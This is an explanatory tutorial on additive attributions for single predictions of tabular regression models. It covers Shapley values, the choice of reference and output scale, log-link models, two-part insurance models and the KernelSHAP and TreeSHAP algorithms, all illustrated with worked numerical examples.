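# Explaining single predictions of tabular regression models: additive attributions and how to read their signs and sizes

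## What an additive explanation of one prediction says

Tabular regression predicts a number from one row of a table. Each row describes a case, such as a house, a patient or a day's weather, and each column holds one feature, such as floor area or age. The model learns from rows with known outcomes how to turn the features into a price, a cost or a temperature. Sometimes the model is a short formula that anyone can read. Often it is an ensemble of several hundred decision trees or a neural network, and nobody can tell by inspecting it why it predicted 410,000 for a particular house.

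A local explanation deals with that one house, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across the whole dataset, for instance which features matter most on average. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) link local explanations to deciding whether to act on a single prediction, and global explanations to deciding whether to use the model at all. They also point out that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the other way round. In a town where few houses have a swimming pool, the pool column will rank low globally but may account for much of the predicted price of a house with a pool.

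Additive attribution is a family of local explanations. It splits one prediction into a constant and one signed amount per feature:

prediction = constant + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature n

A feature's *contribution* is the signed amount that a method assigns to it for one prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines an additive explanation as a linear function of on/off variables, g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. When all features are present, g should match the model's prediction, and when all are absent, g equals the constant φ₀. The explanation is therefore linear in the presence of features, not in their values, and the model itself can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

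A trained model usually needs a value in every column, so a method treats a feature as "absent" by substituting another value. That value comes from the *reference*, the input or set of inputs against which the method compares the prediction. When the reference is a set of rows, often a sample of the training data, those rows are the *background data*. The *base value* is the model's output at the reference, or its average output over the background data, and it is the constant in a Shapley explanation. The *deviation*, which is the prediction minus the base value, is the amount the contributions have to account for. A method has *completeness* if its contributions sum exactly to the deviation. Lundberg and Lee call this requirement local accuracy; other writers call it efficiency or conservation.

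Additive explanations do not always satisfy completeness. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates altered copies of the row, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The constant term of this linear model, called the *surrogate intercept*, need not equal the base value, and the fitted terms need not add up to the prediction.

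### The linear case

Take a model that prices houses by the formula

price = 200,000 + 2,000 × area − 1,000 × age

with area in square metres and age in years. The 200,000 is the *model intercept*, the output when every feature is zero. For a house of 120 m² that is 30 years old, the formula gives 200,000 + 240,000 − 30,000 = 410,000. The average house in the data has 100 m² and is 20 years old, and for that house the formula gives 380,000. With the average house as the reference, the base value is 380,000 and the deviation is +30,000.

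| Feature | This house | Average house | Coefficient | Coefficient × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 120 m² | 100 m² | 2,000 | 240,000 | +40,000 |
| Age | 30 years | 20 years | −1,000 | −30,000 | −10,000 |

The contributions follow from a subtraction. Write out the formula for this house, take away the formula for the average house, and the intercept drops out because it stands in both. What is left is 2,000 × (120 − 100) − 1,000 × (30 − 20), one term per feature. So in a linear model

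contribution = coefficient × (value − reference value)

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, start from the same expression with the mean as reference. They call it "situational importance", a term from Christopher Achen's 1982 book on regression. A positive amount means that the feature raises the prediction for this instance relative to what one would expect without knowing the feature's value, and a negative amount means that it lowers it.

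The coefficient of area is 2,000 for every house in the table, but the contribution of area varies by house. It is +40,000 for this house, zero for a house of 100 m² and −40,000 for one of 80 m². A contribution can also have the opposite sign from its coefficient. Age has a negative coefficient, but a ten-year-old house gets +10,000 from its age because it is newer than average.

The raw product for area, 240,000, belongs to a valid additive split: 200,000 + 240,000 − 30,000 = 410,000. That split compares the house with a new house that has no floor area, and hardly anyone who asks about the price has that comparison in mind.

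The base value of a linear model is easy to confuse with its intercept, and Lundberg and Lee do so in their corollary on linear models. They give the contributions as coefficient times (value − mean) and the constant as b, the intercept. For the example house, that makes 200,000 + 40,000 − 10,000 = 230,000, which is 180,000 below the prediction. The correct constant is the intercept plus each coefficient times its feature's mean, here 380,000. This agrees with the base value that Lundberg and Lee define elsewhere in the same paper as the model's expected output. The intercept alone is correct only when the mean terms sum to zero, as they do when every feature has a mean of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's small example meets this condition. Their model is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the intercept and the average output are both 4. At x₁ = 1/2 and x₂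 = 1/3 the contributions are +1 and −1, so the prediction equals the average output even though both features contribute.

A linear model's output for the average house equals its average output over all houses, but this is not generally true of other models. Suppose a model squares the area, and the background data are two houses of 80 and 120 m². The output at the average area of 100 m² is 10,000, while the average output is 10,400.

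### Interactions and absent features

In the house formula, an extra square metre adds 2,000 whatever the age of the house. If buyers paid more for space in new houses than in old ones, and the model had learned this, area and age would interact. An *interaction* is the part of a feature's effect that depends on the values of other features. When features interact, there is no obvious way to divide the deviation among them.

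Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show why altering one feature at a time can fail to explain a prediction. Their example is a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. When both features are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/4 above the average. Altering either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough, so a one-at-a-time method gives both features zero, and these attributions don't add up to the 1/4 deviation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead measure how much each feature changes the output when it is added to each subset of the other features, then take a weighted average of those changes. This average, the Shapley value, is 1/8 for each feature.

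Any such method needs values for the features it treats as absent. The *interventional* treatment draws them from the background data regardless of the other features, while the *conditional* treatment draws them given the other features' values. If age is absent for the 120 m² house, the interventional treatment draws ages from all the houses in the background data, and the conditional treatment draws them from houses of about 120 m². If large houses in the data are mostly new, the conditional treatment draws lower ages, and the contributions change even though the formula has not. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two treatments agree only when the features are independent. The +40,000 and −10,000 above are interventional contributions.

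### A short history

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a "central solution concept" of that branch of game theory. By 2008 two groups had published general methods for explaining a prediction by contributions, but both altered one feature at a time and so ran into the problem of the two zeros. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to classifiers, with a sampling scheme that made it practical to compute. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2011), in *A General Method for Visualizing and Explaining Black-Box Regression Models*, extended the approach to regression, and their 2014 paper covered both kinds of model. Few people adopted it. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, suggests this was because the papers came without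 code, the computation was slow, and explaining models was not yet a recognised field. LIME appeared in 2016, as interest in the subject was growing, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. They showed that six existing methods shared the additive form, and that among explanations of this form only the Shapley value satisfied three properties they wanted. Molnar credits much of SHAP's success to its open-source Python package. A fast algorithm for tree models followed in 2020.

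### Contribution, slope and causal effect

Readers of such an explanation often confuse a feature's contribution, its slope and its causal effect. The contribution of the example house's area is +40,000, which is how far area moves this prediction from the base value. The *slope* is how much the prediction changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed, and here it is 2,000 per square metre. The causal effect is how much the actual sale price would change if the owner built on another 20 m², which can't be calculated from the formula or the contributions.

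Contribution and slope have different units, since the first is an amount of money and the second is an amount of money per square metre. Sarpong and Commey collect misreadings from applied papers, including the claim that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by that feature's contribution. For the house, this would mean that one more square metre would add 40,000 to the prediction.

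In a linear model, dividing a feature's contribution by its distance from the reference gives the slope. This doesn't work on a curve. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply from zero and then flattens out. At x = 1, with x = 0 as the reference, the single feature accounts for the whole deviation of about 0.993, but the slope there is only about 0.034, so judging by the slope alone would make the feature seem unimportant. Conversely, for a house of exactly 100 m², area contributes nothing, but the slope is still 2,000.

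Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this distinction experimentally. They trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos. They used the known equations to derive one physical benchmark for slopes and others for attributions. They found that the families of methods measure different things, rather than estimating one true explanation with varying accuracy.

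In the same experiment, the network predicted held-out data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999, but its slopes and attributions could differ most from the physical reference values where its predictions were most accurate. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the model depends on its inputs the way the real outcome does, and they give little support for reading its attributions causally.

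The gap can be wider with data from people. Molnar describes a model that learned to assign asthma patients a lower risk from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals treated those patients early and aggressively. An accurate explanation of that model would show asthma with a negative contribution, and a doctor who read it as a causal effect would draw a dangerous conclusion. The same mistake is possible with house prices. Suppose that larger houses tend to stand in better districts and the table has no column for district. The 2,000 per square metre then includes some of the district's value, which an extension would not add. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that authors rarely state those assumptions. This also applies to attributions called "interventional", because the word refers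 to setting the model's inputs, not to changing a house.

### Why regression differs from classification

Much of the work on explaining predictions has focused on classifiers, and Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, advise against applying it unchanged to regression. One reason is that a regression output has a unit. A classifier's score is abstract, so users mostly look at which features rank highest, and benchmarks often check only that ranking. A contribution to a price is an amount of money, and someone may want to use it as one, so it matters more that the contributions sum to the right total (completeness). Any set of scores can be rescaled to sum to that total, but Letzgus and colleagues warn that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed.

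The other reason is that a classifier has a natural point of comparison. Its score is zero at the decision boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", and an explanation can measure how far each feature pushes the input away from that boundary. A price of zero isn't a natural comparison for a house. The house formula gives zero for some inputs, such as a 50 m² house that is 300 years old, but people don't usually want to know why their house is worth more than that one.

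It also does not help to turn the regression into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the price P exceeds 1,000. Letzgus and colleagues observe that very different functions, such as P, tanh(P − 1,000) + 1,000 and P²/1,000, all cross 1,000 at the same point. At P = 1,100, they exceed it by 100, 1 and 210 respectively, so an explanation of the yes-or-no answer cannot recover these amounts. Letzgus and colleagues propose including the comparison in the question. A user would then ask why an item is valued at 1,200 dollars when it usually costs 1,000, and the contributions would account for the 200-dollar difference.

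## Choosing the output scale and the reference

To explain why a model values an item at 1,200 dollars when such items usually cost 1,000, an analyst needs a reference, which defines the usual item, and an output scale, which sets the unit for the difference. The output scale is easier to overlook because many price models work in logarithms and convert to currency only at the end. Both choices come before any computation, and if the analyst does not make them, the software uses its defaults.

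### One house, three references

The house in the earlier example has an area of 120 m² and is 30 years old, and the formula gives a price of 410,000. Suppose that comparable houses on the market average 110 m² and 25 years, and that the large houses in town average 150 m² and 20 years.

| Reference | Base value | Contribution of area | Contribution of age | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average house (100 m², 20 years) | 380,000 | +40,000 | −10,000 | +30,000 |
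| Comparable houses (110 m², 25 years) | 395,000 | +20,000 | −5,000 | +15,000 |
| Large houses (150 m², 20 years) | 480,000 | −60,000 | −10,000 | −70,000 |

Every row uses the same model and house. Area contributes half as much against the comparable houses because the difference in size is half as large, and its contribution is negative against the large houses because this house is smaller. The contributions add up to the deviation in every row, so completeness does not help in choosing a reference, and the choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

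| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| One real row | Why does the model value this house differently from that particular house? |
| The feature means | Why does it value this house differently from an artificial house with the average value in every column? |
| All training rows | Why does this prediction differ from the model's average prediction? |
| A chosen group of rows | Why does this prediction differ from the model's average prediction for that group? |

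A single real house is the easiest reference to explain to a layperson, but its peculiarities affect the contributions. If the neighbour's house is 60 years old, the example house gets +30,000 for its age. Using all the training rows avoids this, but the contributions then depend on which rows the table contains. Adding country houses to the background data would change the contributions even without retraining the model. In a linear model, using the feature means as the reference gives the same contributions as using all the rows, but in other models it generally does not.

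If the analyst chooses a reference group of houses of exactly 120 m², area contributes zero, however much the model adds for space. It therefore makes sense to match the group on features the reader takes for granted, such as the district, and let the features the reader is asking about vary. An analyst can also choose the group by outcome. In an example from the documentation of H2O, a machine-learning platform, a model predicts the age of prostate patients and the background data are the patients over 75.

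### Contrastive explanations

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference consciously, rather than have the method treat it as an implementation detail. They draw on the idea from cognitive psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one they consider normal. In their example, a student who gets a B+ from grading software is better served by a comparison with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, than with all submissions.

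They also prove that, under the interventional treatment of absent features, the contributions against a set of background rows equal the average of the contributions against each row separately. Choosing background data therefore means choosing which one-to-one comparisons to average and how to weight them.

Merrick and Taly describe a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. It gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high to be accepted under a threshold that approves 15% of applications. Against all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Against only the accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, recent accounts still contributed the most, at 0.11, but credit score and income each contributed 0.02 and debt-to-income ratio contributed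 0.03. Most applications in the first comparison had been rejected, so that comparison doesn't show an applicant how they differed from the people who got loans. Merrick and Taly point out that the first explanation would have led a reader to think credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were unimportant.

Other researchers have looked for a single reference that carries no information, such as an all-black picture for an image model. A table of houses has no obvious equivalent, since every house has some area and some age.

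A more serious worry is that people can choose whichever reference supports their case. A seller's agent could use the average house as the reference to show that size adds 40,000 to the prediction, while a buyer's agent could use the large houses to show that it subtracts 60,000. Both would be describing the model correctly. Choosing the reference before looking at any contributions, and stating it next to them, largely prevents this.

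### One temperature prediction against four references

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, varied the reference while holding the model and the input fixed. They used 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. A small neural network took one run's map of yearly temperatures, with 10,512 grid points, and predicted that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the runs. To do this well, it had to pick out the warming common to all runs and ignore the natural fluctuations in each run. For a map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C, which was almost exactly right. The researchers explained this prediction against four references.

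| Reference | Output at the reference | Deviation | Where the main contributions lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map of zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

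With zero as the reference, the explanation shows only that the tropics and subtropics are warm, which keeps the globe well above freezing. Letzgus and colleagues warn that coarse effects like this will dominate an explanation if the reference is poorly chosen. With the pre-industrial mean as the reference, the explanation highlights the regions that the network used to recognise warming. The Himalayas become prominent, and much of the deep tropics no longer stands out.

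In the comparisons with real periods, the high latitudes contributed very little, even though they had warmed strongly since 1850–1880. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable sign of the common trend. The 2025 map differed from the 2022 map by a strong pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, part of the natural El Niño cycle. This pattern also contributed little, which suggests that the network had learned not to rely on it.

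The researchers computed every explanation with both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, and the two methods agreed almost perfectly whenever they shared a reference. They attributed this to the simple network and the nearly linear task, so it may not hold for other models. In this experiment, the choice of reference mattered far more than the choice of method. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to give them the same reference, or the effect of the reference will look like a disagreement between the methods. This is easy to get wrong because some methods have a built-in reference, often zero, that the user never sees.

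### References that match no real case

No year in the climate data has a temperature of zero everywhere, so the network's output for that map is an extrapolation. Using the feature means as the reference causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a column is 1 for detached houses and 0 for others, and 40% of the houses are detached. The mean is then 0.4, a value no house has. A tree that splits this column at 0.5 sends the average house down the same branch as a terraced one. If the model adds a fixed premium for detached houses, the column's contribution for a detached house is the whole premium when the reference is the average house, but 60% of it when the reference is all the rows. Using a real row from near the middle of the data as the reference avoids values that no house has.

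Merrick and Taly found a more extreme case in a model that scores how likely a person is to earn over 50,000 dollars a year. They explained a well-educated person's unexpectedly low score by comparing it with references whose values were drawn evenly from each feature's whole range, as one early Shapley method appears to do. Capital gains received −0.79, slightly more than the score's whole deviation of about −0.75 from the references' average. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. But drawing evenly from the range gives nearly every reference some capital gain, so the explanation compared this person with an unrealistic population.

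With real rows as the reference, capital gains contributed only −0.03 on average. Merrick and Taly grouped the reference rows by the contributions they produced. One group, with 4.4% of the rows, had an average score of 0.99, and against that group capital gains contributed −0.70. Since 4.4% of −0.70 is about −0.03, this group accounts for the whole average. Another group, with 55% of the rows, resembled the person so closely that every contribution was near zero.

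### How many background rows

A larger background sample takes more computing time, so most advice is a compromise. According to the SHAP documentation, 100 to 1,000 random rows is a good size for the tree explainer, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. SHAP's general-purpose KernelExplainer can use the whole training set on small problems, but the documentation recommends a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. The RDocumentation page for the R package kernelshap recommends up to 500 training rows, or a single row where the data have a natural "off" value.

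A hundred rows can be far too few. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, and with 100 random reference rows the hour of the day contributed −10. Because the contribution is an average over rows, they could attach a 95% confidence interval to it in the usual way:

average contribution ± 1.96 × standard deviation across rows / √(number of rows)

The interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, it narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many. At the same spread, 1,000 rows would still leave an uncertainty of about ±8, more than the contribution itself. A feature that varies little across rows needs far fewer rows.

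The small average for the hour was also misleading because positive and negative contributions cancelled. In over 60% of the one-to-one comparisons, the hour had the largest contribution of any feature. Adding more reference rows does not fix this. The solution is to look at the spread of the contributions across the reference rows, or to ask a narrower question, such as why this hour differs from other hours on the same day. H2O has an option that returns a separate set of contributions for each reference row.

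The confidence interval matters when the rows represent a larger population. If the analyst picks 200 particular houses as the comparison, the references are not a sample, and anyone with the same rows can reproduce the base value.

### Logarithmic scales

Prices, costs and claim counts are never negative and often have a few very large values, so analysts like to model them through logarithms. They can replace every price in the training data with its logarithm, train an ordinary regression, and convert the predictions back with the exponential function. Or they can leave the prices alone and choose a training objective with a *log link*, under which the model adds up a raw score and predicts the exponential of that score. tidymodels lists three objectives that work this way for LightGBM, a popular library for tree ensembles: Poisson for counts, gamma for positive amounts, and Tweedie for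 amounts that are often exactly zero. The default squared-error objective applies no conversion.

In both cases, the numbers that the trees add together are logarithms, and an explanation of the raw output is in logarithms too. Suppose that a price model has a base value of 12.50 on the log scale, that area contributes +0.20 to one house and age −0.05. The raw prediction is 12.65, and the predicted price is exp(12.65), or about 311,800. Adding logarithms means multiplying prices, so each contribution becomes a multiplier:

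exp(12.50) × exp(0.20) × exp(−0.05) = 268,300 × 1.22 × 0.95 ≈ 311,800

Area makes the predicted price 22% higher than it would otherwise be, and age makes it 5% lower.

It is tempting to call the 268,300 the average price, but the base value is an average of logarithms, and exponentiating that gives a geometric mean. For n background rows with predicted prices p₁ to pₙ,

exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n) = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

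The geometric mean is below the ordinary average unless all the prices are equal. Two background houses with predicted prices of 200,000 and 360,000 have an ordinary average of 280,000, but their geometric mean is about 268,300, whose natural log is the 12.50 in the example.

The gap can reverse the sign of a contribution. With those two houses as the reference, a predicted price of 275,000 is above the base value on the log scale but 5,000 below the average price in currency. If the model used only one feature, that feature's contribution would be positive on the log scale and negative in currency.

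The multipliers also don't convert into amounts of money that add up. Multiplying 268,300 by 1.22 adds 59,400, and multiplying it by 0.95 subtracts 13,100, for a total of +46,300. The difference between 311,800 and 268,300 is about 43,400, and the remaining 2,900 is an interaction. The two effects are separate on the log scale, but in currency the 5% reduction for age applies to a price that area has already raised. Applying area first gives +59,400 and −16,000, while applying age first gives −13,100 and +56,500. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives +57,950 for area and −14,550 for age against a single reference house priced at 268,300.

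An analyst who needs amounts in currency should apply the attribution method to a function that returns currency, instead of converting log contributions afterwards. The log scale is better for readers who think in percentages, and it often produces simpler explanations when the model's effects multiply.

### Which scale the software returns

The tree explainer in SHAP explains the model's "raw" output by default. For ordinary regression this is the prediction, but for a log-link model it is the logarithm of the prediction. According to the documentation, the sum of the contributions and the base value need not equal what the model's predict function returns. The tree library XGBoost can compute Shapley contributions itself. According to its *Python API Reference*, they sum to the "raw untransformed margin value", which is also the logarithm of the prediction under a log link.

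SHAP's KernelExplainer, by contrast, explains whatever function the user passes to it, so a function that returns prices yields contributions in currency. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the permutation explainer also returns contributions in the units of the prediction. Switching between explainers in the same package can therefore change the scale. None of these tools can detect that an analyst took logarithms of the prices before training, so even an ordinary regression then gives contributions on the log scale, unless the analyst has the explained function convert predictions back to prices.

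H2O, too, returns contributions before the conversion, with an option to rescale them proportionally so that they sum to the final prediction. According to its documentation, the rescaled values are only approximate Shapley values. Rescaling can also give very misleading results near the average. For the 275,000 house, the log deviation is positive but the deviation from the average price is negative, so rescaling the contributions to match the price deviation would reverse every sign.

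With any tool, you can check the scale of the attributions by adding the base value and the contributions for a few rows and comparing each total with the model's prediction. If the total is 12.65 and the prediction is 311,800, the attributions are almost certainly on the natural-log scale, because ln(311,800) ≈ 12.65.

XGBoost models have further constants that can cause confusion. XGBoost's *Intercept* explains that the library stores its starting estimate, base_score, on the scale of the prediction. For a gamma model, base_score is therefore an amount of money and is not comparable with a base value in logarithms. Users can also add a separate amount to each row's raw score. Insurers use this to allow for exposure, the length of time a policy covers. A half-year policy gets log(0.5), about −0.69, which halves its expected number of claims. An explanation should show this amount separately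 because it comes from the length of cover rather than from any feature of the driver.

### Two-part models

Insurers often predict a policy's cost with two models, one for the number of claims and one for the average cost of a claim, and multiply the results. Each model has its own contributions, and multiplying them feature by feature does not give the contributions to the predicted cost. The first two columns below show the two models' contributions for one policy.

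| | Number of claims | Cost per claim | Combined, before correction | Combined, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.10 | 4,000 | 400 | 470 |
| Driver's age | +0.04 | −200 | +155 | +124 |
| Type of car | +0.01 | +1,200 | +195 | +156 |
| Prediction | 0.15 | 5,000 | 750 | 750 |

The expected cost is 0.15 × 5,000 = 750. Multiplying row by row gives 400 for the base values, −8 for age and +12 for the car, a total of 404. This total omits the cross terms, such as the extra claims due to age multiplied by the base cost of a claim.

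Matthews and Hartman (2021), in *mSHAP*, give a way to share them out. A feature keeps every term in which it meets a base value or itself, and it splits each term that involves another feature equally with that feature. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the two base values, D₁ and D₂ for the two deviations, and a and b for the feature's contributions in the two models. The combined contribution is then

μ₁b + μ₂a + ½(aD₂ + bD₁)

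For age this is −20 + 160 + ½(40 − 10) = 155.

The constant so far is 0.10 × 4,000 = 400, the product of two averages. If drivers with more claims also tend to have costlier ones, the average expected cost will be higher than this product, say 470. The difference of −70 must then be spread over the features' contributions so that they and the new constant still add up to the prediction. Matthews and Hartman tried four ways of doing this. Sharing the difference in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions worked best in their simulations, and it produces the last column of the table. The correction is harmless here but could matter for a policy close to the average. If the absolute values of the contributions added up to less than 70, it would turn every positive contribution negative.

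Matthews and Hartman tested mSHAP against KernelSHAP, which can explain the product directly but slowly. Over 2,520 simulated settings with three features, mSHAP gave a contribution the same sign as KernelSHAP 84.8% of the time and the same rank 62.5% of the time. KernelSHAP is itself an estimate, so some of the disagreement may be its own error, but with about one sign in seven differing, an important individual case is worth checking with the slower method. For a model with 45 features, they estimated that explaining five million policies on a laptop would take 131 days with KernelSHAP and less than three hours with mSHAP.

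When both models have a log link, the analyst can add each feature's two log contributions without correction, provided both explanations use the same background rows and treat absent features in the same way. This works because the log of the expected cost is the sum of the two models' log predictions, and Shapley values for a sum of two models are the sums of their Shapley values. The exponential of a feature's total is its multiplier on the expected cost.

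## Computing Shapley contributions (SHAP)

A feature's Shapley contribution is the average change in the model's output when that feature goes from absent to present. To calculate it, write v(S) for the model's average output when the features in a subset S keep the instance's values and the reference supplies the rest. With every feature absent, v(∅) is the base value. With every feature present, v is the prediction. In a model with M features, the contribution of feature i is

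φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

If the features are added one at a time, there are M! orders in which to add them, and the fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula averages, over all orders, how much the output changes when feature i is added. Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write it out for three features. The change has a weight of 1/3 when the feature is added first, 1/6 in each of the two cases where it is added second, and 1/3 when it is added last.

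Take an insurer's model that predicts a person's yearly medical cost as

cost = 3,000 + 8,000 × smoker + 15,000 × smoker × obese

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prediction for an obese smoker is 26,000. With a non-obese non-smoker as the reference, the base value is 3,000 and the contributions have to account for 23,000. Two features can join in two orders.

| Order | Change from smoking | Change from obesity |
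|---|---|---|
| Smoking, then obesity | 11,000 − 3,000 = 8,000 | 26,000 − 11,000 = 15,000 |
| Obesity, then smoking | 26,000 − 3,000 = 23,000 | 3,000 − 3,000 = 0 |
| Average | 15,500 | 7,500 |

Smoking gets its own 8,000 plus half of the 15,000 interaction. Obesity gets only the other half, 7,500, because in this model it adds nothing to a non-smoker's prediction. Other attribution methods divide the same 23,000 differently.

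### The four axioms

The case for averaging over orders rests on a theorem of Shapley's. As Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state it, only one way of dividing the total satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency (completeness): the contributions sum to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that change v by the same amount whenever they join the same subset get equal contributions.
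- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several functions, each contribution is the same weighted sum of the contributions for those functions.

The insurance example shows why these properties allow only one set of contributions. We can treat each term of the formula separately. The constant 3,000 never changes, so neither feature gets any of it. In 8,000 × smoker, obesity is a dummy, so by efficiency smoking gets all 8,000. In 15,000 × smoker × obese, the features are interchangeable, so by symmetry each gets 7,500. By linearity, we add these to get 15,500 for smoking and 7,500 for obesity. The general proof works the same way, because any v is a sum of terms that each equal a fixed amount when every feature in a certain group is present, and zero otherwise.

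Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from three properties. The most substantial is consistency, which requires that a feature's contribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same for every subset of the other features.

The axioms apply to v, which depends on both the model and the reference. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. Suppose x₁ is 2 in 90% of rows and x₂ is 2 in 10%. When both are 2, x₁ gets 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.9, although the model weights them equally. Two earlier researchers had called this a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because the value farther from its mean explains more of the output's difference from the average.

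### Sampling orders

The exact formula needs v for all 2^M subsets, which is 1,024 subsets for 10 features and more than a billion for 30. Each subset requires one model evaluation per background row. The problem is #P-hard, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes, so a fast exact method that works for all models is unlikely to exist. Software therefore either estimates the average or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

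The simplest estimate uses a random sample of orders:

1. Draw a random background row and a random order of the features.
2. Record the model's output for the background row.
3. Replace the row's values with the instance's values, one feature at a time in the chosen order, and credit each change in output to the feature just replaced.
4. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average each feature's changes.

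One pass takes M + 1 evaluations, and the resulting changes in output add up exactly to the prediction minus the output for the background row. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 algorithms and describe this kind of sampling as unbiased but variable. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, as it is for the number of background rows. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version samples separately for each feature, so it can use more evaluations for features whose changes vary widely, but the estimates no longer add up exactly.

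### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the average over orders with a regression. It fits the additive explanation, a constant φ₀ plus a contribution φᵢ for each feature present, to the values of v:

1. Choose a set of subsets, or all of them if there are few features.
2. For each subset S, keep the instance's values for the features in S, fill in the rest from each background row in turn, and average the outputs to get v(S).
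3. Give each subset of s features the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
4. Find the φ values that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between v(S) and the explanation's total for S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, fitting to all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets, which come closest to showing one feature's effect in isolation. With 15 features, a subset of one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a subset of seven.

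The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets because its denominator is zero, so the fit must match those two points exactly. This means φ₀ must equal the base value, and φ₀ plus all the contributions must equal the prediction. In practice, the software uses these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before it runs the regression.

In the insurance example, only the subsets {smoking} and {obesity} remain, with equal weights. Their outputs are 8,000 and 0 relative to the base value, but the two contributions must sum to 23,000. The least-squares solution splits the missing 15,000 equally, which again gives 15,500 for smoking and 7,500 for obesity.

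The regression forces the contributions to add up to the right total, so completeness is no evidence that KernelSHAP has sampled enough subsets. Individual contributions can still be far off. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer model evaluations than sampling orders does to reach similar accuracy, and researchers have since refined how it picks subsets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) mentions a version that picks them by leverage scores, which measure how strongly a data point can influence a regression.

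Approximating Shapley contributions can still be slow for large jobs. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that methods of this general kind would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for a kidney-disease dataset of 333 features with little random error.

### TreeSHAP and its two modes

That 2019 paper presents TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for decision trees and tree ensembles. In each tree, a row follows a series of splits to a leaf, which holds a number, and the ensemble adds up these numbers across its trees. By linearity, each feature's contribution for the ensemble is the sum of its contributions for the individual trees.

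TreeSHAP's *path-dependent* mode needs no background data. To find v(S), it starts at the top of the tree and follows the instance's branch at each split on a feature in S. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. TreeSHAP avoids the exponential time of doing this separately for each subset by going through each tree once and recording what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each node. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley weights depend on subset size. For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D, the running time grows as T × L × D² and hardly depends on the number of features.

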